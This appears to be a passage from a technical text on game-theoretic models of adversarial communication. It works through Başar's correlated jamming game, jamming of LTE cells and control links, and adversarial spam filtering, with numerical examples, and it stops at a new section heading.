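Gaussian noise enters at three points: before the tap (*w*₁), inside the tap (*e*), and after the jammer has added its signal (*w*₂). So

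jammer hears: *x* + *w*₁ + *e*

receiver gets: *x* + *w*₁ + *v* + *w*₂

### What the jammer sends

Başar found the saddle point for every combination of powers and noise levels. The transmitter multiplies each reading by *c*, which uses all its power. The receiver uses a Bayes estimator, which calculates the average value of *u* given the received signal. Here that average is a fixed multiple of the signal.

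The jammer's strategy takes one of three forms. If *w*₂ has variance *n* and there is no other noise, the formulas reduce to those that Başar and Wu (1985) give in *A Complete Characterization of Minimax and Maximin Encoder-Decoder Policies for Communication Channels*:

| Condition | Jammer sends | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *k*² ≥ *c*² | −*x* | 1 |
| *k*² < *c*² and *k*² + *n* > *ck* | −(*k*/*c*)*x* | *n* / ((*c* − *k*)² + *n*) |
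| *k*² < *c*² and *k*² + *n* ≤ *ck* | −((*k*² + *n*)/*c*²)*x*, plus independent noise | (*k*² + *n*)/*c*² |

A jammer with at least as much power as the transmitter cancels the signal. A weaker jammer sends a scaled negative copy of the signal and, in one case, uses its remaining power to send Gaussian noise independent of the signal.

For a transmitter power of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the error without jamming is 1/11, or about 0.091. The next table compares a jammer that can hear the signal with one that can't and so sends only independent noise.

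| Jammer's power | Error, independent noise | Error, listening jammer | Listening jammer sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.110 | −0.10*x* |
| 2.5 | 0.259 | 0.350 | −0.35*x* plus noise of variance 1.275 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.600 | −0.60*x* plus noise of variance 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.974 | −0.95*x* |
| 10 | 0.524 | 1 | −*x* |

Listening helps the jammer most when it and the transmitter have similar power. At a power of 10, a jammer that listens leaves the receiver with no useful information, while one that doesn't listen only halves the value of the transmission.

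At a power of 2.5, the jammer does better by mixing noise with a negative copy of the signal than by using either alone. If it used all its power on the negative copy, it would halve the signal's amplitude and reduce the signal's power to a quarter, or 2.5, against noise of 1. A receiver that adjusted to this would have an error of 1/3.5, or 0.286. Sending −0.35*x* uses only 1.225 of the jammer's power and leaves a signal of 0.65*x*, with power 4.225. Sending the other 1.275 as noise raises the total noise to 2.275, and the error becomes 2.275/6.5, or 0.35.

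A very weak jammer should use all its power to cancel the signal. A jammer with a power of 0.1 can cut the signal's power by 19 per cent by sending a negative copy of it, whereas sending independent noise would raise the noise power by only 10 per cent.

The jammer's tap can be quite noisy before the attack weakens. A jammer with a power of 2.5 would send some noise anyway, so the tap's noise can replace part of its own. The error stays at 0.35 until the variance of the tap noise reaches about 10.4, slightly more than the signal's power, and is still 0.31 at a variance of 90. As the tap noise grows without limit, the jammer's output becomes indistinguishable from independent noise, and the error falls to 0.259. A noisy tap does prevent a jammer with a power of exactly 10 from cancelling the signal completely, because it needs extra power to transmit the negative of everything it hears.

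### Why neither side can do better

Başar proved that this is a saddle point by fixing first the jammer's strategy and then the other side's. Both halves of the proof are short when the jammer's power is 2.5.

Suppose the jammer sends −0.35*x* plus its noise. The transmitter and receiver then have an ordinary Gaussian channel with a signal-to-noise ratio *S* of 4.225/2.275, or 1.857. It carries at most ½ log₂(1 + *S*) bits per use. Describing a Gaussian reading of variance 1 with a mean squared error of *D* takes at least ½ log₂(1/*D*) bits. The error therefore can't be less than 1/(1 + *S*), which is 0.35. Plain amplification already achieves this, so an elaborate code would not reduce the error further.

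Now suppose the transmitter sends *cu* and the receiver divides whatever it gets by *c*, which is the Bayes estimator against this jammer. The estimate is

(*cu* + *v* + *w*₂)/*c* = *u* + (*v* + *w*₂)/*c*.

The mean squared error is the power of *v* plus 1, all divided by 10. It depends on how much power the jammer uses but not on how *v* relates to the signal. A jammer with a power of 2.5 can't raise the error above 0.35, however good its tap is.

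Dividing by *c* alone is what a receiver would do if there were no noise. A receiver that expected independent noise would also multiply by 10/13.5, or 0.74. This gives an error of 0.259 if the jammer can't hear the signal. But the multiplication shrinks every estimate towards zero, and a jammer that hears the signal can shrink them further by sending a negative copy at full power, which raises the error to 0.451.

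When the jammer is strong enough to send only a negative copy, the receiver has to shrink its estimates because little of the signal is left. Part of the receiver's error is then a multiple of −*u*, and the jammer increases that part most by sending its own multiple of −*u*. Başar used the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how strongly two signals of given power can be correlated, to show that this is the jammer's only best response.

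In the mixed case, every full-power jamming signal causes the same error for a receiver that divides by *c*, but only Başar's mixture leaves the receiver unable to do better with another rule. If the jammer sent only independent noise, the receiver could reduce the error to 0.259 by shrinking its estimates.

Budkuley, Dey and Prabhakaran (2014), in *Correlated Jamming in a Joint Source Channel Communication System*, extended the result to blocks of readings and a jammer that knows the whole transmitted block in advance. Treating each reading separately is still an equilibrium for both sides. They also solved a version in which the transmitter sends random bits. If the jammer can flip 20 per cent of the bits on average and noise flips 10 per cent, the jammer does best to flip bits at random, regardless of their values, and 26 per cent of the bits arrive wrong.

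### What the guarantee is worth

The transmitter and receiver can calculate the 0.35 bound without predicting what the jammer will do. The bound holds even if the jammer misjudges the channel, behaves irrationally or changes its method every day, as long as its average power stays within 2.5. The equilibrium strategy in the Alpcan-Başar intrusion game gives no such protection. Researchers who train classifiers against the worst alteration of an input within a set limit want a similar guarantee.

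The protection adds little error when there is no jammer. The receiver that divides by *c* then has an error of 0.1, compared with 0.091 for one that knows the channel is clear. The protection adds more error against a jammer that can't listen, raising it from a possible 0.259 to 0.35.

The receiver also doesn't need to know the jammer's power exactly. With these numbers, dividing by *c* is the right rule for any jammer power between about 0.13 and 7.9, although the bound rises with the power. If the jammer's power were 20, though, the rule's error could reach 2.1, more than twice what the receiver would get by ignoring the radio.

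The bound also applies only to the average error. A jammer could save its power and transmit at 25 during a tenth of the readings. The error would then be 2.6 for those readings and 0.1 for the rest, which still averages 0.35. This may not matter for a daily temperature average, but it could matter a good deal for a storm warning.

### Bits and arbitrarily varying channels

Mean squared error suits a measurement, but a digital radio's designer usually cares about how many bits get through. Robert McEliece and Wayne Stark had already studied a jammer whose signal had to be independent of the transmitter's. Their payoff was mutual information, which measures how much the received signal reveals about the transmitted one. On a Gaussian channel, the jammer's best choice is again Gaussian noise. McEliece's *Communication in the Presence of Jamming* (1983) explains that such games have a saddle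 point because mutual information is concave in the transmitter's strategy and convex in the jammer's, so a generalised form of John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Neither player gains by making its signal depend on earlier ones.

In the running example, the channel carries up to 1.73 bits per use without a jammer and 0.97 with independent jamming at a power of 2.5. A listening jammer cuts the rate to 0.76. The same mixture as before achieves this because both payoffs depend on the signal-to-noise ratio.

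These rates assume that the jammer follows a fixed probability rule. In an arbitrarily varying channel, a jammer controls the channel's state and can change it from one symbol to the next in any pattern. Brian Hughes and Prakash Narayan analysed the Gaussian version in 1987, assuming that the transmitter and receiver share a randomly chosen code that the jammer doesn't know. If the jammer's power limit applies to every message, the transmitter and receiver can still communicate reliably at rates up to 0.97 bits per use.

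If the power limit applies only to the average over many messages, the jammer can again save its power for one message in ten. At a power of 25, it reduces the channel to about 0.23 bits per use for that message, and a code designed for 0.97 bits per use fails. No positive rate is then completely safe, because the jammer can always choose fewer messages and jam them with more power, so a designer has to decide what share of failed messages is acceptable.

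If the transmitter and receiver share no secret, a jammer that knows the code can also send a plausible message of its own. The receiver may then be able to narrow the possibilities to a short list but not tell which message is genuine. Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels*, studied jammers that can't hear the transmission and whose power is limited over every short stretch of a message. They found that, in some cases, this tighter limit lets the receiver identify a single message at rates that would otherwise have allowed only a list.

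*Shannon meets von Neumann* (2018) models coding against a jammer as a zero-sum game with messages of finite length. The game may have no exact saddle point, but the gap between what the two sides can guarantee shrinks to zero as messages get longer, for all but a finite number of transmission rates.

### A jammer with its own thermometer

In Başar's game, the jammer hears the transmitted signal. Başar and Wu considered a jammer that knows the reading itself, perhaps from its own thermometer next to the weather station.

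If the transmitter always sends *cu*, the jammer can work out the signal from the temperature, and nothing has changed. The transmitter can instead send *cu* or −*cu*, choosing the sign at random each time and telling the receiver through a side channel. The jammer knows the temperature but not the sign, so a signal that would cancel half the transmissions would strengthen the other half. Knowing the temperature therefore no longer helps the jammer, and the error falls from 0.35 to 0.259.

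The two signs must be equally likely. If the transmitter chose the positive sign 60 per cent of the time and the receiver kept the same rule, a jammer that assumed the sign was positive could raise the error to about 0.30.

Başar and Wu also showed that this game has no saddle point if the transmitter can't randomise. A transmitter that commits first can guarantee an error of at most 0.35, while a jammer that commits first can guarantee an error of at least 0.259. The order of play therefore matters, as it did in the alarm game.

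Akyol, Rose and Başar (2015), in *Optimal Zero-Delay Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel*, note that the transmitter and receiver can share the random sign without a side channel by running identical pseudo-random number generators. The sign doesn't help against the jammer in Başar's original game, because that jammer hears the signal with its sign and sends the negative of what it hears.

Akyol and colleagues kept the random sign but dropped the assumption that readings and noise are Gaussian. With other distributions, the transmitter and receiver can sometimes do better than plain amplification with a curved rule, such as one that stretches small readings more than large ones. The jammer therefore tries to shape its noise so that no curved rule helps. They call the requirement for this the matching condition.

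Suppose the reading and the channel noise have the same distribution, and the transmitter, jammer and noise all have a power of 1. The jammer's best choice is to send independent noise with that same distribution. The receiver then gets the sum of three independent, identically distributed quantities, so its best estimate of the reading is a third of the total. This estimate is linear in the received signal and has a mean squared error of 2/3.

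In general, the combined noise from the jammer and the channel must have a distribution related in a particular way to that of the reading. When no suitable noise exists, Akyol and colleagues approximate the best jamming numerically. They assume that the jammer, transmitter and receiver all know every distribution, which is a strong assumption for a jammer attacking someone else's weather station.

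### Delay, phase and fading

To cancel a signal, the jammer has to hear *x* and add its negative before *x* reaches the receiver. Each reading in the game is independent of the last, so a jammer that is one reading late knows nothing useful about the current one and can only send noise. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) describes the same difficulty for a defender, whose cancelling signal always lags behind the attacker's signal unless the defender can predict it.

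Phase errors also weaken the jamming. If a full-strength negative copy is out of step by 10 degrees, about 3 per cent of the signal's power survives. In the example with a jammer power of 10, a receiver that adjusts would then have an error of about 0.77 instead of 1. At 60 degrees, the remaining signal is as strong as the original, so the jammer has achieved nothing. On a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi channel, 60 degrees corresponds to about two centimetres of extra path.

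A radio signal also changes strength and phase as it travels. Kashyap, Başar and Srikant (2004), in *Correlated Jamming on MIMO Gaussian Fading Channels*, proved that if these changes follow a common fading pattern and the jammer doesn't know their current values, hearing the signal doesn't help it. Any copy of the signal it sends is as likely to strengthen the original as to weaken it, so the jammer does best to send independent noise. When they held the channel constant, they recovered the three forms of Başar's solution. They used mutual information as the payoff, but the reasoning suggests that for many moving radios, the figures for independent noise are closer to what a jammer could achieve.

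In *Mutual Information Games in Multi-user Channels with Correlated Jamming*, Shafiee and Ulukus found the same with two transmitters. They also considered a jammer that knows the fading, which it might learn by eavesdropping on the receiver's reports to the transmitters. If the jammer knows both the fading and the signals, the game may have no equilibrium. In that case, Shafiee and Ulukus worked out the transmitters' best choice assuming the jammer sees it and responds.

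A jammer can still cancel a signal in favourable conditions. *Acoustic Integrity Codes* (2020) describes cancellation as harder than ordinary jamming but cites laboratory demonstrations, including one against predictable GPS signals. In *GhostLock*, Ahmad, Ansari and colleagues (2026) suppressed GPS signals at a stationary receiver in a laboratory. The cancelling signal had to match the original in amplitude, delay, frequency and phase. These results make Başar's listening jammer a reasonable worst case for a fixed receiver and a predictable signal. Unpredictable readings sent to a moving receiver are much harder to cancel.

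### Moves the game leaves out

Başar's game also limits what the players can do. If the jammer has a power of 10, the transmitter's choice of signal makes no difference, because every choice gives an error of 1. A real weather station could change frequency, point its antenna elsewhere, or store the readings and send them after the jammer had gone, but the game doesn't include these options.

The jammer can't move or stop either, and it has no reason to stop, because its payoff doesn't penalize using power up to the limit. Transmitting drains a real jammer's battery and makes it easier to locate. If the payoff included these effects, the jammer might prefer to stay silent some of the time, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. The receiver could still rely on the 0.35 bound, which holds for any jammer within the power limit, but the transmitter might be wasting power defending against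 an attack that wasn't happening.

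## A smart jammer against a mobile phone network

Başar's weather station has only one channel, whereas the sender in the earlier channel-choice game had several, of which the jammer could block one. If there are 10 channels and the jammer can block three in each time slot, both sides should still choose uniformly at random. The sender then gets through 70 per cent of the time, whichever three channels the jammer blocks. If the sender instead used a favourite channel 20 per cent of the time and the others equally, the jammer would always block the favourite and two others, and the success rate would fall to 62 per cent.

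Random hopping stops working if the jammer can find the sender's new channel and retune to it within the same slot. If a slot lasts 10 milliseconds and the jammer needs 4 to do this, it spoils the last 6 milliseconds of every message. Unless the message can survive that loss, the success rate falls to zero. The sender could hop every 3 milliseconds, which would force the jammer to go back to guessing, or use a code that tolerates the loss but carries less data.

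D'Oro, Galluccio and colleagues (2014), in *Defeating jamming with the power of silence*, studied another defence against a jammer that reacts to transmissions. The sender encodes information in the time between packets, which the jammer can't alter by destroying the packets' contents. If the gaps last 10, 20, 30 or 40 milliseconds with equal probability, each gap conveys 2 bits and the sender transmits about 80 bits a second, enough for a short text message but not for a phone call. A jammer that transmitted continuously could presumably hide the gaps, but the one in this game has limited energy.

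### Paying for power

In Başar's game, power is free up to a limit. Now let each side pay for what it uses. If the sender transmits with power *T*, the jammer with power *J*, and the channel has noise *N*, the payoffs are:

sender: ln(1 + *T*/(*N* + *J*)) − *aT*

jammer: −ln(1 + *T*/(*N* + *J*)) − *bJ*

Here *a* and *b* are the prices of a unit of power. Setting the derivative of each payoff with respect to that player's own power to zero gives *T* + *N* + *J* = 1/*a* and *T*/(*N* + *J*) = *b*/*a*. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore equals the ratio of the two prices whenever the jammer transmits.

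Suppose the noise power is 1 and the sender's penalty is 0.1 per unit of power. Without a jammer, the sender transmits at a power of 9. A jammer with the same penalty transmits at 4, the sender cuts its power to 5, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 9 to 1. If the jammer's penalty is 0.4, it transmits at only 1 and the sender at 8. At a penalty of 0.9 or more, jamming isn't worthwhile, so the jammer doesn't transmit.

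Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev (2007), in *A Jamming Game in Wireless Networks with Transmission Cost*, proved that a game of this kind with several channels has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium generalises water-filling, a standard rule for dividing power among channels, in which the sender treats the noise levels as the uneven floor of a tank and pours in power until the surface is level. If two channels have noise of 1 and 4, and each player's transmission cost is 0.1 per unit of power, the jammer adds 4 to the quiet channel and 1 to the noisy one. This raises both to 5, and the sender puts a power of 5 into each.

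Each player in that game knows who the other is. In *MAC games for distributed wireless network security with incomplete information*, Sagduyu, Berry and Ephremides (2010) considered transmitters that may be selfish or malicious and are unsure of one another's types, as in the ad hoc network game. They found conditions under which selfish transmitters get more data through when uncertainty about types increases.

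For example, suppose a malicious node gains 1 by spoiling a selfish node's transmission and uses energy worth 0.6 to do so. If it knows that its neighbour is selfish, it jams. If there is an even chance that the neighbour is also malicious and has no traffic to spoil, the expected gain is only 0.5, so the node stays silent. Sagduyu and colleagues also let nodes update their beliefs in repeated play, and a selfish node could lose the protection of this uncertainty once its neighbours had inferred its type.

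### Attacks on an LTE cell

LTE (Long Term Evolution) is the 4G standard for mobile phone networks. A jammer can disrupt an LTE cell by interfering with only the few control signals that phones depend on. *Smart Jammer and LTE Network Strategies in An Infinite-Horizon Zero-Sum Repeated Game* (Aziz, Li and colleagues, 2019) models a contest between a base station and a jammer that has learned the cell's parameters and synchronised with the network.

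Each side has five actions, and any action in the first column can meet any action in the second.

| Jammer | Base station |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Operate normally |
| Jam the pilots, reference signals that phones need to decode data | Boost the pilots, leaving less power for other signals |
| Jam the pilots and the uplink control channel, which carries phones' reports to the base station | Throttle every phone's data rate |
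| Jam the pilots, the broadcast channel and the channel that phones use to join the cell | Move to another frequency within its band |
| Jam the pilots, the uplink control and joining channels, and a signal that tells phones how to read control data | Reset its timing, handing active sessions to neighbouring cells |

The jammer is either a cheater or a saboteur. A cheater is a user of the network who wants a larger share of its capacity, so its payoff rises with its own data rate and falls as more phones connect. A saboteur wants to do as much damage as possible, so its payoff rises as the number of connected phones and their average data rate fall. The game is zero-sum, so the base station tries to minimize the jammer's payoff.

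Aziz and colleagues estimated the payoffs by simulating a single cell in MATLAB and scaled them so that normal operation without jamming has a payoff of −1. The next table shows the jammer's payoff when it attacks the pilots and the uplink control channel.

| Base station's response | Cheater | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Boost pilots | −0.82 | −0.98 |
| Throttle | −2.06 | −0.46 |
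| Change frequency | −1.14 | −0.88 |
| Reset timing | −0.80 | −0.99 |

If the base station knows that it faces a cheater, the cheater uses this attack, which is its best action whatever the base station does, and the base station throttles, which is its best response to every attack. Against a known saboteur, both sides randomise. The saboteur jams either the pilots alone or the combination in the last row of the action table, with nearly equal probability, and the base station operates normally 59 per cent of the time and resets its timing otherwise. The saboteur's payoff is −0.989, which means that it barely hurts the network in this model.

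The probabilities in the saboteur's game are fragile because they depend on differences of about 0.002 between simulated payoffs. Raising one of the payoffs for the attack on the pilots and uplink control channel by 0.0005 would make the saboteur prefer that attack.

Throttling also looks better than it should. Under the cheater's payoff matrix, it is the base station's best choice even when the cheater does nothing, because the payoffs leave out the data that honest users lose. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that they omitted some costs of the base station's actions, such as the cost of changing frequency or timing. They chose a zero-sum game partly because they knew of no practical method for solving non-zero-sum games in which one side lacks information.

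### Hiding what the jammer knows

The full game has infinitely many rounds, and chance picks the jammer's type once, at the start. The jammer learns its type, while the base station knows only the probability of each type. Both know the payoff matrices, and the main solution method assumes that each sees the other's action after every round.

A jammer can reveal its private information by acting on it. In an example adapted from the theory of repeated games that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed in the 1960s, a jammer wants to cut off one of two users. The network's operator doesn't know which one and can protect only one at a time. The jammer scores 1 if it jams its target while the operator is protecting the other user.

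In a single round, the jammer should attack its target directly, which succeeds half the time. If it does this in a repeated game, the network sees whom it attacked and protects that user from then on, so the jammer never succeeds again. If it instead attacks a random user in every round, it reveals nothing and succeeds a quarter of the time. Hiding the target is better than revealing it if each round matters more than half as much as the one before.

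The saboteur has a similar reason to look like a cheater, since a base station that expects a cheater will throttle everyone's data, which is what a saboteur wants. In Aziz and colleagues' simulations, the saboteur used the cheater's preferred attack whenever the initial probability of a cheater was at least 0.25, so the base station could not learn from the attack which type it faced. Aziz and colleagues describe this as misleading play for long-term advantage.

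The payoff table suggests a simpler reason, which is that the saboteur gives up nothing by imitating a cheater. If both types attack the pilots and uplink control channel, the base station does best to throttle when the probability of a cheater is above about 0.32, and to change frequency when that probability is between 0.24 and 0.32. Against either response, that attack is also the saboteur's best action in the current round, so the saboteur would choose it even if the game lasted only one round.

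Later rounds count for little in these simulations. Each round has a tenth of the weight of the one before, so the first makes up 90 per cent of the total payoff. When Aziz and colleagues raised that ratio to 30 per cent, the saboteur kept up the imitation until the probability of a cheater fell to 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.25, it does seem to have been protecting its secret for later.

### Computing the strategies

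The endless game is hard to solve exactly. Aziz and colleagues use a method from Li and Shamma's *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017), which approximates the solution by looking a few rounds ahead. In each round, the jammer solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) and plays the first move of the solution. With five actions, there are 625 possible sequences of attacks over four rounds and nearly 10 million over ten, so the simulations looked only four rounds ahead.

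Between rounds, the jammer only needs to track the probability that its past actions imply for each type. The base station can't calculate these probabilities because it doesn't know the jammer's strategy. Instead, it keeps a running score for each type by comparing its results so far with the worst result its strategy should allow against that type. It then uses the scores in its own linear program.

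One attack is informative if a cheater is unlikely at the start. When the prior probability of a cheater was 0.05, a single round raised the probability to 0.25, where it stayed. Bayes' rule implies that a saboteur would have chosen the same attack only about 16 per cent of the time in that case. A saboteur revealed itself fully when the prior probability of a saboteur was 0.9 or more.

Aziz and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that needs no information about the jammer's actions. If the two types of jammer are equally likely, the base station plays its strategy against a known cheater half the time and its strategy against a known saboteur the other half. This rule did better than the adaptive method when the jammer was a saboteur but the base station thought that type unlikely. The researchers interpret this as an advantage of not being open to deception.

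That comparison is a little unfair to the adaptive method, because the base station doesn't know which type of jammer it faces. At even odds, throttling all the time holds a cheater to −2.06 and a saboteur to −0.46, an average of −1.26. The simpler rule gives −1.43 and −0.72, an average of −1.08, which is worse for the base station. Throttling is therefore a reasonable bet at those odds, even though it does worse against a saboteur.

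The adaptive method must identify the attack after every round, which Aziz and colleagues expect to be harder when the signal is weak. A separate algorithm must detect whether a jammer is present. The base station's strategy took about 12 rounds to settle, but the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. Resetting the cell's timing, which interrupts service, therefore takes one round, just as changing the pilot power does.

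### A limited number of attacks

The LTE jammer can attack in every round. In *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2010), Gupta, Langbort and Başar instead studied a jammer that can block only a fixed number of the commands a controller sends to a machine over *N* steps. Gupta explains in *Control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2011) that this limit represents the jammer's energy.

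Both sides see the state of the machine. At each step, the jammer blocks the command only if the machine is far enough from where it should be. The threshold depends on the step and on how many attacks the jammer has already used. *A Survey on Security and Privacy in Emerging Sensor Networks* notes that no general formula exists for the solution when the jammer can attack more than once.

A simplified case shows how the deadline affects timing. Suppose a jammer has one attack left, and blocking a command does damage that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently at each step. The jammer sees the amount before deciding whether to attack. At the last step, it should attack whatever the damage, and gains 0.5 on average. With two steps left, it should attack now only if the damage is above 0.5. This rule gains 0.625 on average, so the threshold with three steps left is 0.625.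 With ten steps left, the threshold is 0.85.

With two attacks and three steps left, the threshold is only 0.375, because an unused attack is worth nothing at the end. Without a deadline, and with each step counting 10 per cent less than the one before, a jammer with one attack would keep its threshold at 0.63 while it waited. A defender who knows the deadline should expect a jammer that has been quiet to become less selective near the end.

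Both the sender and the jammer can have limited energy. DeBruhl, Kroer and colleagues (2014), in *Power napping with loud neighbors*, solve such a game backwards, starting from states with little energy left. Suppose a sender has one message and a jammer has energy for one attack. With two slots left, each picks a slot at random, and the message gets through half the time. With three slots left, the sender should transmit at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise go on to the two-slot game. The extra slot raises the message's chance of getting through to 2/3. The same method gives a chance of 0.7 for ten slots and three attacks, equal to that for ten channels with three blocked.

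Defending can also use up energy. Signori, Pielli and Chiariotti (2019) point out in *Jamming the Underwater* that an attacker can exploit a node's defences to drain its battery. Boosting the signal or repeating a message may therefore help the jammer even when the message gets through.

Ugrinovskii and Langbort (2017) observe in *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* that a jammer using a strict threshold reveals itself, because a controller whose commands disappear exactly when the machine crosses certain thresholds can be certain that it is under attack. In their game, the jammer chooses among link conditions that lose messages at different rates, instead of blocking messages directly. They give conditions under which the jammer's best strategy is to choose at random, so that the attack looks like a poor connection.

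The jammer may also know less than it does in the 2010 game. In *A dynamic transmitter-jammer game with asymmetric information*, it can tell whether a transmission is happening but not what the transmission contains. The transmitter can choose to stay silent, but if it transmits only when it has something important to send, the jammer knows that every transmission is worth blocking.

### Learning which channel to use

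A radio can also use reinforcement learning, which needs no payoff matrix or model of the jammer. The radio might keep a score for each channel, raising it when a message gets through and lowering it when one fails.

How much a radio gains from remembering recent slots depends on how the jammer chooses channels. If the jammer sweeps through the ten channels in a fixed order, the radio can learn the pattern and avoid every attack, which raises its success rate from 0.7 to 1. If the jammer chooses three channels uniformly at random in each slot, the radio has no pattern to learn and its success rate stays at 0.7.

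Learning can make a radio do worse against a jammer that adapts. A radio might learn to stay on a channel after a success and move to another at random after a failure. A jammer that knows this rule blocks the channel the radio just used after a success, and three of the other nine after a failure. The radio's success rate falls to 0.4, well below what it would get by hopping at random. A high score against a fixed jammer in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a radio would do against one that adapts. A simulation also can't show how quickly real equipment detects jamming and retunes unless someone has measured those delays.

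### Drones without a radio link

In the war in Ukraine, drone operators change frequencies to escape jamming, and the opposing side widens the range of frequencies it jams. The channel game describes this fairly well. But since 2024 both armies have also flown attack drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them. None of the games above includes this move, because they all assume the message has to travel by radio.

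The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to the length of the spool. Suppose that, because of these problems, a fibre-guided drone reaches its target 60 per cent of the time, while a radio-controlled drone always does unless the jammer blocks its channel. With ten channels, the operator should switch to fibre once the jammer can block five or more. Being able to block more than five doesn't help the defender any further. The defender still has to keep the jammer on, because otherwise the operator could go back to radio and get through every time. To stop the fibre-guided drones, the defender needs moves that are also missing from the games, such as hanging nets over roads or shooting the drones down.

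## A spam filter and a spammer who reads it

A spam filter must classify a message using only the message itself, which the spammer writes to get past the filter. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each change to the message reduces the spammer's utility and the filter anticipates the changes. They knew of no earlier systematic approach to the problem.

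### Paying for words

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, the standard choice for spam at the time. It gives each word a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It then adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and an advertisement for cheap flights scores 3. If "conference" and "seminar" each score −1.6, adding both brings the total to −0.2 and the message gets through. In the simplest version of the game, each added word lowers the spammer's payoff by 1 and a delivered message raises it by 20, so the spammer will add at most 20 words. If a message would need more, the spammer sends it unchanged.

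The filter responds to the spammer's best plan. For each message that arrives, it works out which originals the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their shares of spam. Suppose half of all mail is spam, "cheap flights" makes up 10 per cent of spam, and its easiest disguise is "cheap flights conference". At first, the disguised version makes up 0.1 per cent of spam and 0.2 per cent of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter lets it through. Once the spammer adopts the disguise, its share of spam rises to 10.1 per cent. The message is now about 50 times as likely to be spam as not, and the filter blocks it.

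The same reasoning makes the filter more lenient towards plain "cheap flights", because a spammer who followed the best plan would never send it undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues found that this leniency could reduce false alarms. However, it would also let through a spammer who dropped the disguise.

The experiment tested the filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The next table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

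| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Add words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages in every case. The anticipating filter blocked one when the spammer used synonyms and none otherwise.

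These results are close to a best case for the filter. The simulated spammer followed exactly the plan assumed in the filter's design, at prices that were given to the filter, and nobody had altered the filter's training data.

### One round of replies

Dalvi and colleagues calculated one reply by each side instead of an equilibrium, partly because there are so many possible filters. If a message can contain or omit each of five words, there are 32 possible messages. A filter can block or pass each of them, which makes about 4.3 billion possible filters. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words. Calculating an equilibrium would also require the exact probability of every message. Dalvi and colleagues also considered it highly unrealistic to assume, as an equilibrium does, that spammers play optimally.

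The 2004 paper states that a Nash equilibrium exists in a restricted version of this game, where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, and leaves the general case open. In *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Dasgupta and Collins (2019) misread the paper and describe both players as using Nash equilibrium strategies.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, play never settled. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, which makes those words common in spam. The retrained filter no longer counts them as evidence of legitimate mail, so the spammer switches to other words. The first set then becomes rare in spam again, the filter resumes counting it as evidence of legitimate mail, and the spammer returns to it. The filter's payoff alternated between two values. Play in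 the alarm game cycles in a similar way when neither player randomises.

### Choosing at the same time

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, looked for an equilibrium directly. In their game, the filter chooses a weight for each feature of a message while the sender chooses how to change its mail, and neither sees the other's choice. The sender represents everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Honest senders and the filter both want legitimate mail to arrive, so the game isn't zero-sum.

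They wanted conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium. If it has two, the filter may play one while the sender plays the other, and both can do arbitrarily badly. Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in their proof, and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives corrected conditions. The new proof relies on Rosen's 1965 theorem, as does the uniqueness proof for Alpcan and Başar's continuous intrusion game.

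The main conditions are that both players' losses are smooth and convex, that the two losses curve equally as the spam score changes, and that both players face large enough penalties for extreme choices. The sender is penalized for changing messages and the filter for using large weights. In the version based on logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, the strengths of these two penalties must multiply to at least 1 if all messages count equally. If the sender's penalty strength is only 0.5, for example, the filter's must be at least 2, which stops the filter from relying heavily on a few words that the sender can easily change.

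In tests, repeated runs still reached the same solution when the product was a quarter of the required value. When it was even smaller, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues used four collections totalling about 480,000 e-mails: one from an e-mail provider, one from public mailing lists, one of their own mail, and a public benchmark from 2007. They trained each filter on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter blocks with the share of blocked messages that are spam, and has a maximum of 1.

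On the provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they made the equilibrium changes. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases. Preparing for an active spammer therefore lowered the score by 0.033 if there wasn't one and raised it by 0.013 if there was. The tradeoff was better on the mailing-list collection, where the loss was 0.003 and the gain was 0.018.

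That comparison used a simulated spammer, but Brückner and colleagues also trained filters on old mail and tested them on 80 batches of real mail that arrived later. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 batches and worse in 5. Its advantage was small on the 2007 benchmark, which covers only three months, and shrank on the provider's mail as the training set grew.

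The people who sent this mail had never seen the filters under test. The results show that the equilibrium filters performed better as e-mail changed over several years, and some of that change was probably a response to other filters. The results can't show whether spammers would respond to these filters as the game predicts.

### Publishing the filter first

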